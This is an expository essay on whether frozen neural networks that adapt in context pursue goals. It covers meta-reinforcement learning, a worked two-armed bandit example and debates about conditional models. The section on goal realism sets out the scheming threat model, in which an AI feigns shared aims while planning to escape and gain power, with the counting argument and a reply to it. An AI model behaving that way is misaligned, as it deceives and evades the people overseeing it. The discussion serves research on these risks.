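# Does in-context adaptation count as pursuing a goal, or only as executing a learned update rule?

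## In-context adaptation and the dispute over goals

In-context adaptation occurs when a neural network improves at a task through information in its input or its activations (the temporary values it computes as it runs), while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay frozen. A language model adapts this way when a few worked examples in its prompt improve its next answer. Some networks that act in an environment receive their own past actions and the resulting rewards as input, and their later actions earn more reward. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, after the method of training a system by trial and error on a numerical reward. To an observer, such a network seems to pursue a goal, yet everything it does follows from a computation that training fixed beforehand.

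*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a network of this kind in a simulated room called Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with one goal square. Each episode starts at the centre and lasts 20 steps, and at each step the network moves one square or stays put. It receives its own coordinates but not the goal's. It gets a reward of 1 at each step it is on the goal square and 0 otherwise. In its first episodes in a new room, the network wanders and gets little reward. Once it has found the goal, it returns there, and over further episodes its score approaches the best possible. Its weights stay fixed throughout, and only the record of moves and rewards in its input grows.

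One description of these events is that the agent was pursuing reward, so it looked for the reward, found it and went back for more. This description is short and predicts well. If the goal is in a different corner of a new room, the agent will search again and settle on that corner.

The other description is that the network runs a rule it learned in training. Before it entered the room, its weights already determined what it would do after every possible record of moves and rewards, including those in which the reward appeared in the far corner. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026), a theoretical paper on transformers (the type of network behind current language models), states that if the parameters do not change at test time, any adjustment must come from the forward pass over the new context (the single run from input to output).

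The agent's behaviour in the room fits equally well with pursuing a goal and with executing a learned rule. Every network with frozen weights executes a learned rule, so doing so does not by itself show that the agent has no goal. A chess program also runs fixed code, and people still readily say that it is trying to win. The open questions are whether the learned rule contains or amounts to a goal, and where any such goal came from.

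### Two nested processes

Two nested processes produce this behaviour. First, meta-training uses an ordinary training algorithm to adjust the weights, $\theta$, slowly over many tasks. The model then adapts more quickly within a single context, with $\theta$ fixed.

The tasks come from a meta-training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is a range of tasks with their probabilities. For Dark Room, a task $m$ is a room with the goal in a particular place. While the network works on a task, its history up to step $t$ is

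$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions and $r$ for rewards. The network's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after a history $h$. The meta-objective is the quantity by which meta-training selects weights. In the standard case it is the expected total reward over tasks:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

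where the actions come from $\pi_\theta$ and $T$ is the last step of the network's time with one task.

Meta-training draws a task, lets the network act, changes $\theta$ to raise $J(\theta)$, and repeats with another task. After meta-training $\theta$ is fixed, but behaviour in a new task still changes from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$ to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{t+1})$, because the history has grown by one action, one reward and one observation. The learned update rule is the fixed mapping, stored in the weights, from the history so far to the next change in behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes the update rule, and it operates on the weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, stress that the learned rule can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights, with its own effective learning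 rate and way of exploring.

The length of $T$ strongly affects whether exploration is worthwhile. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) ran the network for several episodes in the same environment, carried its internal state from one episode to the next, and scored it on the total reward. A detour that earns nothing in the first episode can then raise the total by helping in the second. The objective doesn't have to mention exploration, because, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the need to explore follows from maximising reward over all the episodes together. Duan and colleagues tested this in small mazes that were new to the network. Its successful routes to the target averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, though it occasionally lost track of where the target had been and searched for it again.

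Reward has two roles in this setup, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. Wang and colleagues give the same number to the network, as an input, and to the algorithm that tunes its weights. "Reward signal" here means only the input, which the network receives while it acts. The score used to train the weights is separate, even when the two numbers are equal, and has no further influence after meta-training. The input is still necessary after meta-training. When Wang and colleagues withheld it, their network performed at chance level on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

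Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, argues that learned reinforcement learning algorithms are close to the default. According to the post, such an algorithm needs four ingredients: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. Most agents worth building have the first three. The fourth is easy to meet, since even "solve this maze" becomes a distribution of tasks once the starting position varies. The author admits that this last step is somewhat pedantic, and having all four ingredients does not guarantee that an agent will learn such an algorithm. But the step does blur the line between an agent that has learned to learn and one that merely adjusts, so the question about goals applies well beyond systems that researchers built to adapt.

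### How researchers obtain adapting agents

Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, used by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, is the oldest of the main methods. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, receives its past actions and rewards as inputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise $J(\theta)$. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Training runs across episodes so that exploration earns reward, and the model then adapts by reflecting on feedback, with no change to its weights.

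Laskin and colleagues trained the Dark Room network by a different method, which they named Algorithm Distillation. They ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks, saved the complete record of each run, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in those records. Because the recorded behaviour improves over each run, a network that predicts it accurately must also predict the improvement.

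In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer without learning records. It learned to predict the optimal action from a current position and some interactions from the same task. They tested it in their version of Dark Room on goals held out of training, and it took a direct path once its context contained one arrival at the goal. It also explored when it started with no data, although nothing in its training rewarded exploration.

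Language models may be able to learn from rewards given only in a prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, asked a model for an answer, added the answer and a numerical score to the prompt, and asked again. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the best one was kept. GPT-4.1 also assigned the numerical scores, under a different prompt. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, likewise found that language models learn from rewards in classification tasks, though they report fundamental limits in how the models reason about their errors. Researchers dispute whether to call this "reinforcement learning". *Reward Is Enough* presents its evidence as a "duck test", in which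 a process that behaves like reinforcement learning in enough respects probably is reinforcement learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) disagrees and places the process closer to learning from examples in a prompt.

A similar doubt applies to the smaller networks. They may be conditional models, networks that recognise which familiar task they face and act accordingly, without a general method of learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as one hypothesis about the early recurrent agents, which did well only on tasks similar to those in their training. Alver and Precup (2021) reached a related view through the experiments in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* They hold that the changing activations work as belief states, which are running estimates of which of several related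 tasks the agent is in. Dark Room has only 81 squares, so a network could do very well there by crossing off squares until one remained. The behaviour in the opening case does not rule this out.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024) named the two views of goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They define goal realism as the view that goals are real internal factors that precede behaviour and are fundamental to explaining it. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals only sorts and summarises patterns of behaviour. On the reductionist view, a trained system has a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and an observer may find it convenient to summarise them as a goal. The observer attributes the goal after the behaviour occurs, even when the observer is the system itself.

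Belrose and Pope are reductionists, which shows in the version of realism they attack. They take it from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which describes a way of talking on which a model has a "goal slot" and a cleanly separable "goal-achieving engine". If the contents of the slot change, the engine works toward the new goal. A realist could make a weaker claim, for instance that goals are real but spread through the network and tangled up with its skills. The goal slot is still the clearest version of realism, and the one that arguments about scheming depend on most.

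In this literature, scheming means that an AI system deceives people into thinking it shares their aims while it plans to escape, gain power and pursue aims of its own. In Carlsmith's counting argument for expecting scheming, a system without ulterior motives needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well for now. There are therefore more kinds of schemer than of non-schemer, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would "prove" that neural networks never generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed elsewhere. But networks do generalise, so a defender of the counting argument needs some reason to count goals when counting behaviours gives the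 wrong answer. One possible reason is goal realism, the view that the goal comes first and the behaviour follows from it, which would make possible goals the natural thing to count. This reason is not available if goals are summaries of behaviour, because there is then no separate set of goals to count.

Adapting networks bear on this dispute because, at first sight, they seem to combine a fixed skill with a changeable goal. They search and return in the same way in each room, and the reward signal supplies a new target each time. They also resemble what Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), named a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process. Under the original definition, that process is a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. An update rule, however, can raise reward without searching over anything. Conjecture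 counts meta-trained agents as a case of learned optimisation, but regards search and planning as the real source of danger and does not claim that every such agent plans.

### Adapting, having a goal, and whose goal it is

Whether a system adapts can be measured by holding $\theta$ fixed, letting $h$ grow, and checking whether performance rises. A positive result does not yet show whether the system has a goal. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work by Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), in which a recurrent network predicted the values of unfamiliar functions and received, at each step, the correct answer for the previous step. Its predictions improved while its weights stayed constant. It took no actions in an environment and received no reward, and few people would say it wanted anything. A system could also have a goal without adapting. For example, a policy trained in a single room,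 with the target always on the same square, could walk there from any starting point without learning anything on the way.

Measurements cannot settle whether a system has a goal, because the answer depends on what counts as a goal. Song and colleagues invoke Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received signal. By that standard, the Dark Room agent has a goal almost by definition. A goal realist will ask what inside the network functions as the goal, while a reductionist will accept the word "goal" if it helps predict what the network does next.

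Someone who accepts that the agent has a goal may still deny that the goal is its own. Here, a goal is a system's own if the system's internal organisation determines what it aims at, and still does so when that aim diverges from the meta-objective. Training methods differ on this point more than their similar results suggest. In Song and colleagues' experiments, people state the aim in the prompt in plain English. They describe the task, label the number as a reward and, in some rounds, tell the model to improve on its best earlier answers. A recurrent meta-trained agent gets no such instruction, but meta-training selected its weights because they raised $J(\theta)$, so its aim also has an obvious source outside the agent. The source is harder to identify for Laskin and colleagues' network. Meta-training selected its weights for predicting what another algorithm would do next, not for earning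 reward, yet the network still pursues reward in a new room.

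## A learned update rule in a two-armed bandit

Nobody can write down and read the update rule that a large network has learned, but a two-armed bandit problem is small enough that we can derive the best possible rule by hand. We can then describe the agent exactly, both as pursuing reward and as executing a rule, and see where the two descriptions differ.

At each step the agent pulls one of two arms and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Meta-training draws one of two tasks with equal probability. In task A, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In task B these probabilities are swapped. The task stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent sees only which arms it pulled and the rewards it received. The meta-objective is the expected total reward.

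### Deriving the best policy

Before the first pull, the odds on task A are even. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, after each event, by the probability of that event in A divided by its probability in B. A win on arm 1 has probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A loss on arm 2 has the same two probabilities and therefore the same effect. A loss on arm 1 or a win on arm 2 divides the odds by 4. With $W$ for wins and $L$ for losses, let

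$$n = (W_1 + L_2) - (L_1 + W_2).$$

The odds on A are then $4^n$ to 1, and

$$P(A \mid h) = \frac{4^n}{1+4^n}.$$

In the history, only $n$ affects the correct probability of A, so an agent with a single win on arm 1 and an agent whose 51 pulls net out to $n=1$ should both put that probability at 0.8.

The expected payment from the next pull is $0.2 + 0.6\,P(A \mid h)$ on arm 1 and $0.8 - 0.6\,P(A \mid h)$ on arm 2.

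| $n$ | Probability of A | Expected payment, arm 1 | Expected payment, arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

So arm 1 is the better next pull when $n$ is positive, and arm 2 is better when $n$ is negative. Taking the better next pull every time also maximises the total payment, because the choice of arm affects the payment but not the information the agent gets. Whichever arm it pulls, $n$ rises by 1 with probability 0.8 in task A and falls by 1 with probability 0.8 in task B. In most bandit problems, by contrast, a player may benefit from giving up some payment now to learn about a neglected arm. When $n=0$ the arms are equally good, so any rule for ties will do, and the agent here pulls arm 1.

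The result is old. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem*, credit Bradt and colleagues with the proof for two payoff probabilities that sum to 1, and Feldman with a generalisation beyond simple wins and losses. Kobzar and Kohn (2022), in *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit*, write the rule as the sign of $2G_1 - 2G_2 + s_2 - s_1$, an expression equal to $n$, where $G$ is the total payment from an arm and $s$ is the number of pulls.

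A frozen network that followed this policy would show in-context adaptation. Its expected payment is 0.5 on the first pull, 0.68 on the second and 0.74 on the fourth, and it approaches 0.8 as $n$ drifts away from zero. In either task, the network eventually pulls only the better arm with probability 1.

### Two descriptions of the same policy

One description of this agent is that it maximises expected reward. It works out the probability of each task, compares the arms' expected rewards and pulls the better arm. Another is that it keeps a counter, adding 1 after a win on arm 1 or a loss on arm 2 and subtracting 1 after a loss on arm 1 or a win on arm 2. It pulls arm 1 unless the counter is below zero. The second description doesn't refer to tasks, probabilities or an aim.

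The two descriptions predict the same arm after every history that can arise. They also agree on histories the policy would never produce, such as ten wins in a row on arm 2 followed by a forced return to arm 1, because the probability of A depends only on $n$. Nobody could tell them apart by feeding the agent any sequence of pulls and payments.

The policy also doesn't show how confident the agent is, if it is confident at all. Kobzar and Kohn point out that the best policy is the same for every gap between the two arms. Had meta-training used probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each event would have multiplied or divided the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, but the agent would still have pulled the same arms after the same histories. The figure in the claim that the agent is "80% sure of task A" at $n=1$ therefore comes from the training tasks and can't be inferred from the agent's behaviour.

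Telling the descriptions apart therefore takes a change in the training or a test in a world unlike the training tasks.

### Inverting the reward signal

Suppose meta-training still scores the weights by the true payments but inverts the reward signal, so that the signal is 1 when a pull pays nothing and 0 when it pays. If the network counts as before, treating every 1 as a win, its counter equals $-n$. The best rule is then reversed, pulling arm 1 when the counter is negative and arm 2 when it is positive.

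This agent earns exactly as much as the original by leaving the arm that delivers 1s and staying with the arm that delivers 0s. "Maximise the payment" still correctly describes what it does in training, but "maximise the reward signal" no longer does. With the ordinary signal, both phrases described the same behaviour, so that behaviour could not have shown which description was better.

Suppose the weights are then frozen and the ordinary signal is restored. In task A the counter drifts upward, and the agent pulls arm 2 when the counter is positive, so with probability 1 it settles on that arm, which pays 0.2. It then collects few payments and few 1s, and further experience in the task will not correct it.

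### Testing on arms that training never included

The original agent can also be tested on arms with rewards of 0.6 and 0.9. Arm 2 is better, but neither training task resembles this one.

As long as $n$ is zero or more, the agent pulls arm 1, and $n$ rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. A random walk that tends upward in this way will at some point drop one step below its start with probability $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. In the remaining third of cases the agent never pulls arm 2 at all. Once $n$ is below zero, the agent pulls arm 2, where a payment lowers $n$. The counter then falls with probability 0.9 and rises with probability 0.1, so from −1 it climbs back to zero with probability $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. If it does, the agent is back where it began. Let $x$ be the probability that an agent starting at $n=0$ settles on arm 1. Then

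$$x = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{9}\cdot x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{9}{25} = 0.36.$$

So the agent settles permanently on the worse arm more than a third of the time. The rule it learned treats payments from arm 1 as evidence against arm 2, which was correct in both training tasks but is wrong here. After 100 pulls of arm 1, the counter is at about 20. If this were one of the training tasks, the odds would then be about a trillion to one in favor of arm 2 paying only 0.2, even if the agent had never tried it.

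The figure of 0.36 depends heavily on the rule for ties. If ties go to arm 2, the probability of settling on the worse arm drops to 0.04, and if the agent flips a coin, as in Kobzar and Kohn's version, it is 0.17. All three rules earn the same expected reward in meta-training, so the meta-objective doesn't favor any of them, but the choice can change the failure rate ninefold in a new environment.

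Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm from 1933, does not get stuck like this. The version with independent uniform priors starts by treating every payoff probability as equally likely for each arm, and it keeps a separate tally of each arm's successes $S$ and failures $F$. At each step it draws a random value for each arm from a $\text{Beta}(S+1, F+1)$ distribution, which represents how likely each payoff probability is given that arm's tally, and pulls the arm with the higher draw. Wins on arm 1 do not change the tally for arm 2. If arm 2 has had few pulls, its distribution stays wide, so it eventually produces a high draw and is pulled again.

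*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) bounds this algorithm's expected regret, the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. Over $T$ pulls of $K$ arms, regret grows no faster than the order of $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$, so the loss per pull shrinks toward zero. The counter agent keeps losing about 0.11 per pull on average, because it has a 0.36 chance of being stuck on an arm whose average reward is 0.3 lower. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves the stronger result that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the algorithm matches the best achievable long-run rate of regret.

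On the training tasks, the counter agent does better than Thompson sampling. Wang and colleagues note that Thompson sampling does worse than it could when the arms are correlated, because it doesn't use what one arm reveals about the other. The counter agent relies on the correlation in A and B, which is why it does well there and fails on arms paying 0.6 and 0.9. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) states that the Bayesian account of a meta-trained predictor carries over to a new environment to the extent that the training distribution gave that environment some probability, and here the training distribution gave the new arms none. A trained network may have learned something other than the ideal counter, so its behavior under such conditions has to be measured.

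However, getting stuck does not always indicate a bad prior. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, reports proofs that a player who discounts future reward and plays optimally can fail to identify the better arm, because at some point further exploration is no longer worth the reward it would give up. That player accepts the risk of being wrong as part of maximising reward, whereas the counter agent is wrong because its rule does not allow for arms like these.

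### Swapping the payoffs partway through

In the last variation, the agent plays task A until $n=20$, and then the two arms swap payoffs without any announcement. The agent keeps pulling arm 1, which now pays with probability 0.2, so the counter falls by 0.6 per pull on average. The agent changes arm only when the counter has fallen 21 steps to −1, which takes $21/0.6 = 35$ pulls on average. In that time it collects about 7 payments, while arm 2 would have given it about 28.

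The delay grows with past success. After 1,000 pulls in task A, the counter is near 600, and the agent would take about another 1,000 pulls to abandon an arm that had gone bad. A person playing for money would surely suspect a change much sooner.

The counter gives every loss equal weight, from the first pull to the latest, because the payoffs never changed within an episode during meta-training. Different training would make a different rule best. If there had been a 1% chance of the payoffs swapping before each pull, the probability of A could never rise above 0.99, and three losses in a row on arm 1 would always be enough to move the agent to arm 2. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) studies networks trained on data sources with abrupt changes of this kind.

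At every step of the last two tests, the agent pulled an arm with the highest expected reward on the assumption that the task was A or B and would stay fixed. The tests therefore refute the claim that it does whatever earns most in the environment it is actually in, but they don't show that it was only running a counter and never trying to get reward. It may still be maximising expected reward relative to the assumptions built in by training, just as a person who acts on a false belief may still be trying to succeed. This description and the counter specify the same function on every possible input, so no further behavioural test can decide between them for the frozen agent in this example.

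### The Bayesian account of meta-training

The match between the best policy and Bayes' rule extends beyond bandits. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that meta-training in general pushes a network with memory toward Bayesian behaviour, with the meta-training distribution as its prior.

Task A produces 80% of the meta-training episodes in which the history so far gives $n=1$, because such histories are four times as common in A as in B. A change to the weights that makes arm 1 more likely after these histories therefore helps in four episodes out of five and hurts in the fifth. Training pushes the network toward arm 1, although neither the programmer nor the training algorithm computes the probability of a task. In effect, the proportion of these episodes that comes from each task already matches the task's posterior probability under Bayes'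 rule. Ortega and colleagues call the result amortised inference, meaning that meta-training performs the inference in advance and the frozen network only has to map histories to outputs.

What the network learns to average depends on how it is trained. In one of the schemes that Ortega and colleagues set out, an expert who knows the task $m$ supplies the right action, and the network learns to predict it. The trained policy is then approximately

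$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) \approx \sum_m P(m \mid h_t)\, \pi^*_m(a \mid h_t),$$

where $\pi^*_m$ is the expert's policy for task $m$. This is a form of Thompson sampling, with the meta-training distribution as the prior. Training on reward leads instead to the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a \mid h_t) = \sum_m P(m \mid h_t)\, Q_m(a \mid h_t),$$

where $Q_m$ is the total future reward to expect in task $m$ after taking that action. Both formulas average over the possible tasks, weighted by their probability given the history, but they prescribe different behaviour. At $n=1$ in the bandit, the network trained on expert actions pulls arm 1 on 80% of occasions and expects a payment of 0.61. The network trained on reward pulls arm 1 every time and expects 0.68. Lee and colleagues' transformer, which learned to predict optimal actions, fits the expert scheme, and the recurrent agents of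 Wang and colleagues fit the reward scheme. An observer might call the consistent agent the more single-minded of the two, yet the difference comes entirely from what the training algorithm scored.

This shows mathematically that a policy with the highest possible $J(\theta)$ is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under that prior. The conclusion nearly follows from the definition of $J(\theta)$, which is itself an average over tasks. A real network reaches this optimum only if it can represent the best policy, its memory holds enough of the past, and training finds the optimum. Ortega and colleagues describe this last assumption as very strong. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) observe in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible in complex environments,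 so a network there can at best approximate it.

The prediction holds up well on small problems. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal solutions they could calculate. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour. On bandits with independent arms, Wang and colleagues' earlier network lost less reward than Thompson sampling but more than the Bayes-optimal policy. Transformers also came close to the Bayesian benchmark in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), where the gap practically vanished after three or four examples in the input.

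### What optimal behaviour leaves open about the mechanism

Many mechanisms could produce the bandit policy. A network might keep the single number $n$, four separate tallies of wins and losses, or an estimate of the probability of task A. It might calculate and compare the expected reward from each arm. If episodes lasted only three pulls, it could store the whole policy as a list of seven entries, one for each history it could meet before a pull. All of these earn the same reward, so the meta-objective does not determine which one the network learns.

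Ortega and colleagues make a limited claim about the inside of the network. To act optimally, the network has to keep a sufficient statistic in its memory, which is a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the next choice. In the bandit, $n$ is the smallest such summary. The theory does not require a network to find the smallest one, and Ortega and colleagues note that training runs from different starting points can produce different internal mechanisms.

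Mikulik and colleagues tested the structural claim by trying to translate between the internal states of a trained network and those of the Bayes-optimal agent. One system can simulate the other if a translation preserves the outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well. The reverse simulation was often less accurate, probably because the networks retained distinctions that a minimal summary drops. For example, a network predicting coin tosses may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although both call for the same prediction.

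In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into those of the Bayes-optimal agent, which weakens the evidence from matching states. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives nearly every history its own distinct state, from which a flexible translation can recover almost anything. A good translation therefore doesn't show that the network uses the recovered information to choose an arm. The output comparison is better evidence, but it supports the claim that the network's computation is similar to the Bayes-optimal agent's more than the claim that the two are identical.

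*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) describes two agents that behaved similarly but differed internally. On a two-armed bandit, a standard recurrent agent and a variant with added prediction modules both came close to the Bayes-optimal reward, but the variant's internal states matched the Bayes-optimal belief states more closely. The agents' scores alone gave no reason to suspect this difference.

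The problem is worse for large language models, because nobody knows the correct posterior for a task in natural language. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that earlier work on such tasks could not distinguish real Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorised templates, so it uses artificial tasks with a known posterior.

A post by Conjecture applies Ortega and colleagues' formula for an agent trained on expert actions to agents trained on reward. An agent could approximate the average over tasks by sampling a few likely ones, working out the consequences of its actions in each, and choosing the action that does best overall, which looks much like planning. The reward formula would support the same reading. But Conjecture acknowledges that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once, and the bandit shows how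 little computation such a heuristic can need. The ideal policy weighs two possible worlds by their probabilities and picks the arm with the higher expected reward, and a network can reproduce this policy in full by adding and subtracting 1.

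## Learning algorithm or conditional model

A network can play the bandit perfectly by adding and subtracting 1, so it is fair to doubt whether such a network is learning anything. Perhaps it only responds to what it has observed, as every policy does. On this deflationary view, what looks like an agent learning how to get what it wants is an ordinary reaction to input, and without learning there may seem to be no goal either.

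### Responding to observations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a comment under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about a neuroscience paper on networks trained with bandit problems. He thought anyone who knew basic reinforcement learning theory should have predicted the paper's result. The best policy on an unfamiliar bandit depends on which arms have produced rewards so far, and reinforcement learning, when it works, finds a policy close to the best. A network trained on many bandits will therefore try the arms and then stay with one that produces rewards.

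Shah compared this with a network that plays the video game Pong and decides how to move its paddle by looking at where the ball is. The Pong player can see the ball, while the bandit player has to infer the better arm from past payments. But even a Pong player needs a little history, because a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Whenever the current observation leaves out something relevant, the best policy depends on earlier observations too.

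Shah accepted both descriptions of the bandit network, that it conditions on observations and that training gave rise to a separate learning algorithm. He objected to treating its behaviour as evidence about its mechanism, particularly as evidence that it runs a search. Any intelligent policy would adapt while it runs, so seeing one adapt reveals very little about how it works. Nevan Wichers, another participant in the debate, gave an example of how simple the mechanism could be. With 90% probability, the policy picks the image that led to the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise it picks at random. This rule explores, exploits and improves with experience, but it never compares the likely outcomes of different actions.

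The post's author replied that some of these networks also solve unfamiliar mazes, and found it hard to imagine how they could do so reliably without searching for the exit. But a person can search a maze by keeping one hand on the wall, without comparing any routes. The original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a different kind of search, an internal one through options, and reaching the exit does not show that this took place.

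### From weather forecasts to general learning

AI safety researcher Abram Demski made a similar point in 2020 with a series of imagined weather forecasters. In the simplest world, rain always lasts exactly two days, and a system trained there predicts a second wet day and then sun. Nobody would call its forecasts learning, since it is just applying a pattern it acquired in training. In the next world, wet and dry spells vary in length, and each day tends to resemble the one before. After a single rainy day, the system predicts more rain, which an observer could describe as learning from one example. If the chance of rain also rises with each consecutive wet day, the system gets better at predicting rain as the spell goes on, even though it is no longer being trained.

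Finally, suppose the pattern itself changes over time, so that wet and dry days alternate for a while, then repeat as rain-rain-sun, then follow some other rule. A system that predicts well here must pick up many kinds of regularity from recent days, and it starts to resemble a general-purpose learner. Demski argued that it may still have only a very good model of the weather, but he allowed that, with enough variety, a general method of adapting may be easier to learn than all the particular patterns.

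A small calculation shows how little can separate the two descriptions. Suppose it rains each day with a fixed but unknown probability, and every value is equally likely at the start. After $r$ rainy days and $s$ sunny days, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{rain tomorrow}) = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

Three rainy days at the start raise the forecast chance of rain from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and then 4/5. We would naturally say that a system making these forecasts is learning how rainy the place is.

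Suppose instead that an urn determines the weather. It starts with one ball marked "rain" and one marked "sun". Each morning someone draws a ball, which sets the day's weather, and puts it back with another of the same kind. The weather so far determines the contents of the urn, so there is no hidden quantity to learn, yet the formula for the probability of rain tomorrow is the same. Any given sequence of wet and dry days also has the same probability in both worlds. A system that counts wet and dry days therefore does the same computation in both, though in one it is estimating an unknown rate and in the other it is keeping track of the urn's contents.

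### Learning a task and locating one

Demski still thought there was a distinction worth keeping. He took it from a dispute about GPT-3, a language model that could do some arithmetic after a few examples in its prompt. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the examples probably indicated that arithmetic was the current task, rather than teaching GPT-3 how to do it. Demski called this locating a task, as opposed to learning one. A system that only locates tasks is a conditional model, and he wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for systems with a general-purpose learning algorithm. When asked which label fit the reinforcement learning agents under discussion, he said he had no idea.

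He also gave a case that is hard to classify. After a minimal demonstration, GPT-3 could write good literary parodies of Harry Potter, which was a new task. But it relied heavily on prior knowledge of English and of literary styles, and it could not have relearned the task in an alien language.

Demski thinks the distinction matters for safety because a system that locates familiar tasks stays close to what its training covered, while one that learns on the fly has more room to become capable at something its designers did not intend. Another participant in the discussion under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* warned against taking too much comfort from this, because researchers who misjudge which abstractions a system has learned may also misjudge what it can do just by locating familiar tasks.

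In his exchange with Shah, Demski described a fuzzy spectrum from just learning a task to learning how to learn, and Shah found this reasonable. A stronger claim from the discussion is that the spectrum is continuous throughout, which would mean that conditional models and general learners differ only in degree.

Experiments on small predictors give some support to a sharper division. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels differently for each task. Their transformer received a series of labelled examples from one task and had to label the next image. With few training tasks, it memorised them and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it improved within a series, but only on tasks from its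 training, which is location in Demski's sense. It needed at least 8,192 training tasks to learn in a general way. It then improved on new scramblings and even on pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. After 99 examples, it labelled 62% of the clothing pictures correctly. It labelled only 19% of colour photographs of objects correctly, so its method was more general than location but far from universal.

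In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, as when rain tends to follow rain. The setup is close to Demski's weather, but with ten states instead of two. A network can predict such a sequence by identifying which known chain produced it and using the stored probabilities for that chain. It can also count what has followed the current state so far, which works even for chains that weren't in the training set. The first method is better for the training chains because it needs a shorter sequence.

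When there were few chains, the networks learned to identify them. Above a threshold number, they abruptly learned to count instead, without first learning to identify chains. For a range of numbers above the threshold, identifying gradually replaced counting during training, so the same network could be a general learner and later a conditional model. Gibson and colleagues traced the two methods to different circuits, which favours Demski's view that the distinction is real. However, in a simplified model, the type of circuit that identifies chains could also handle new ones under some conditions. The experiments tested only prediction, so they do not show whether the same distinction applies to agents that act for reward.

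### Tasks that require learning

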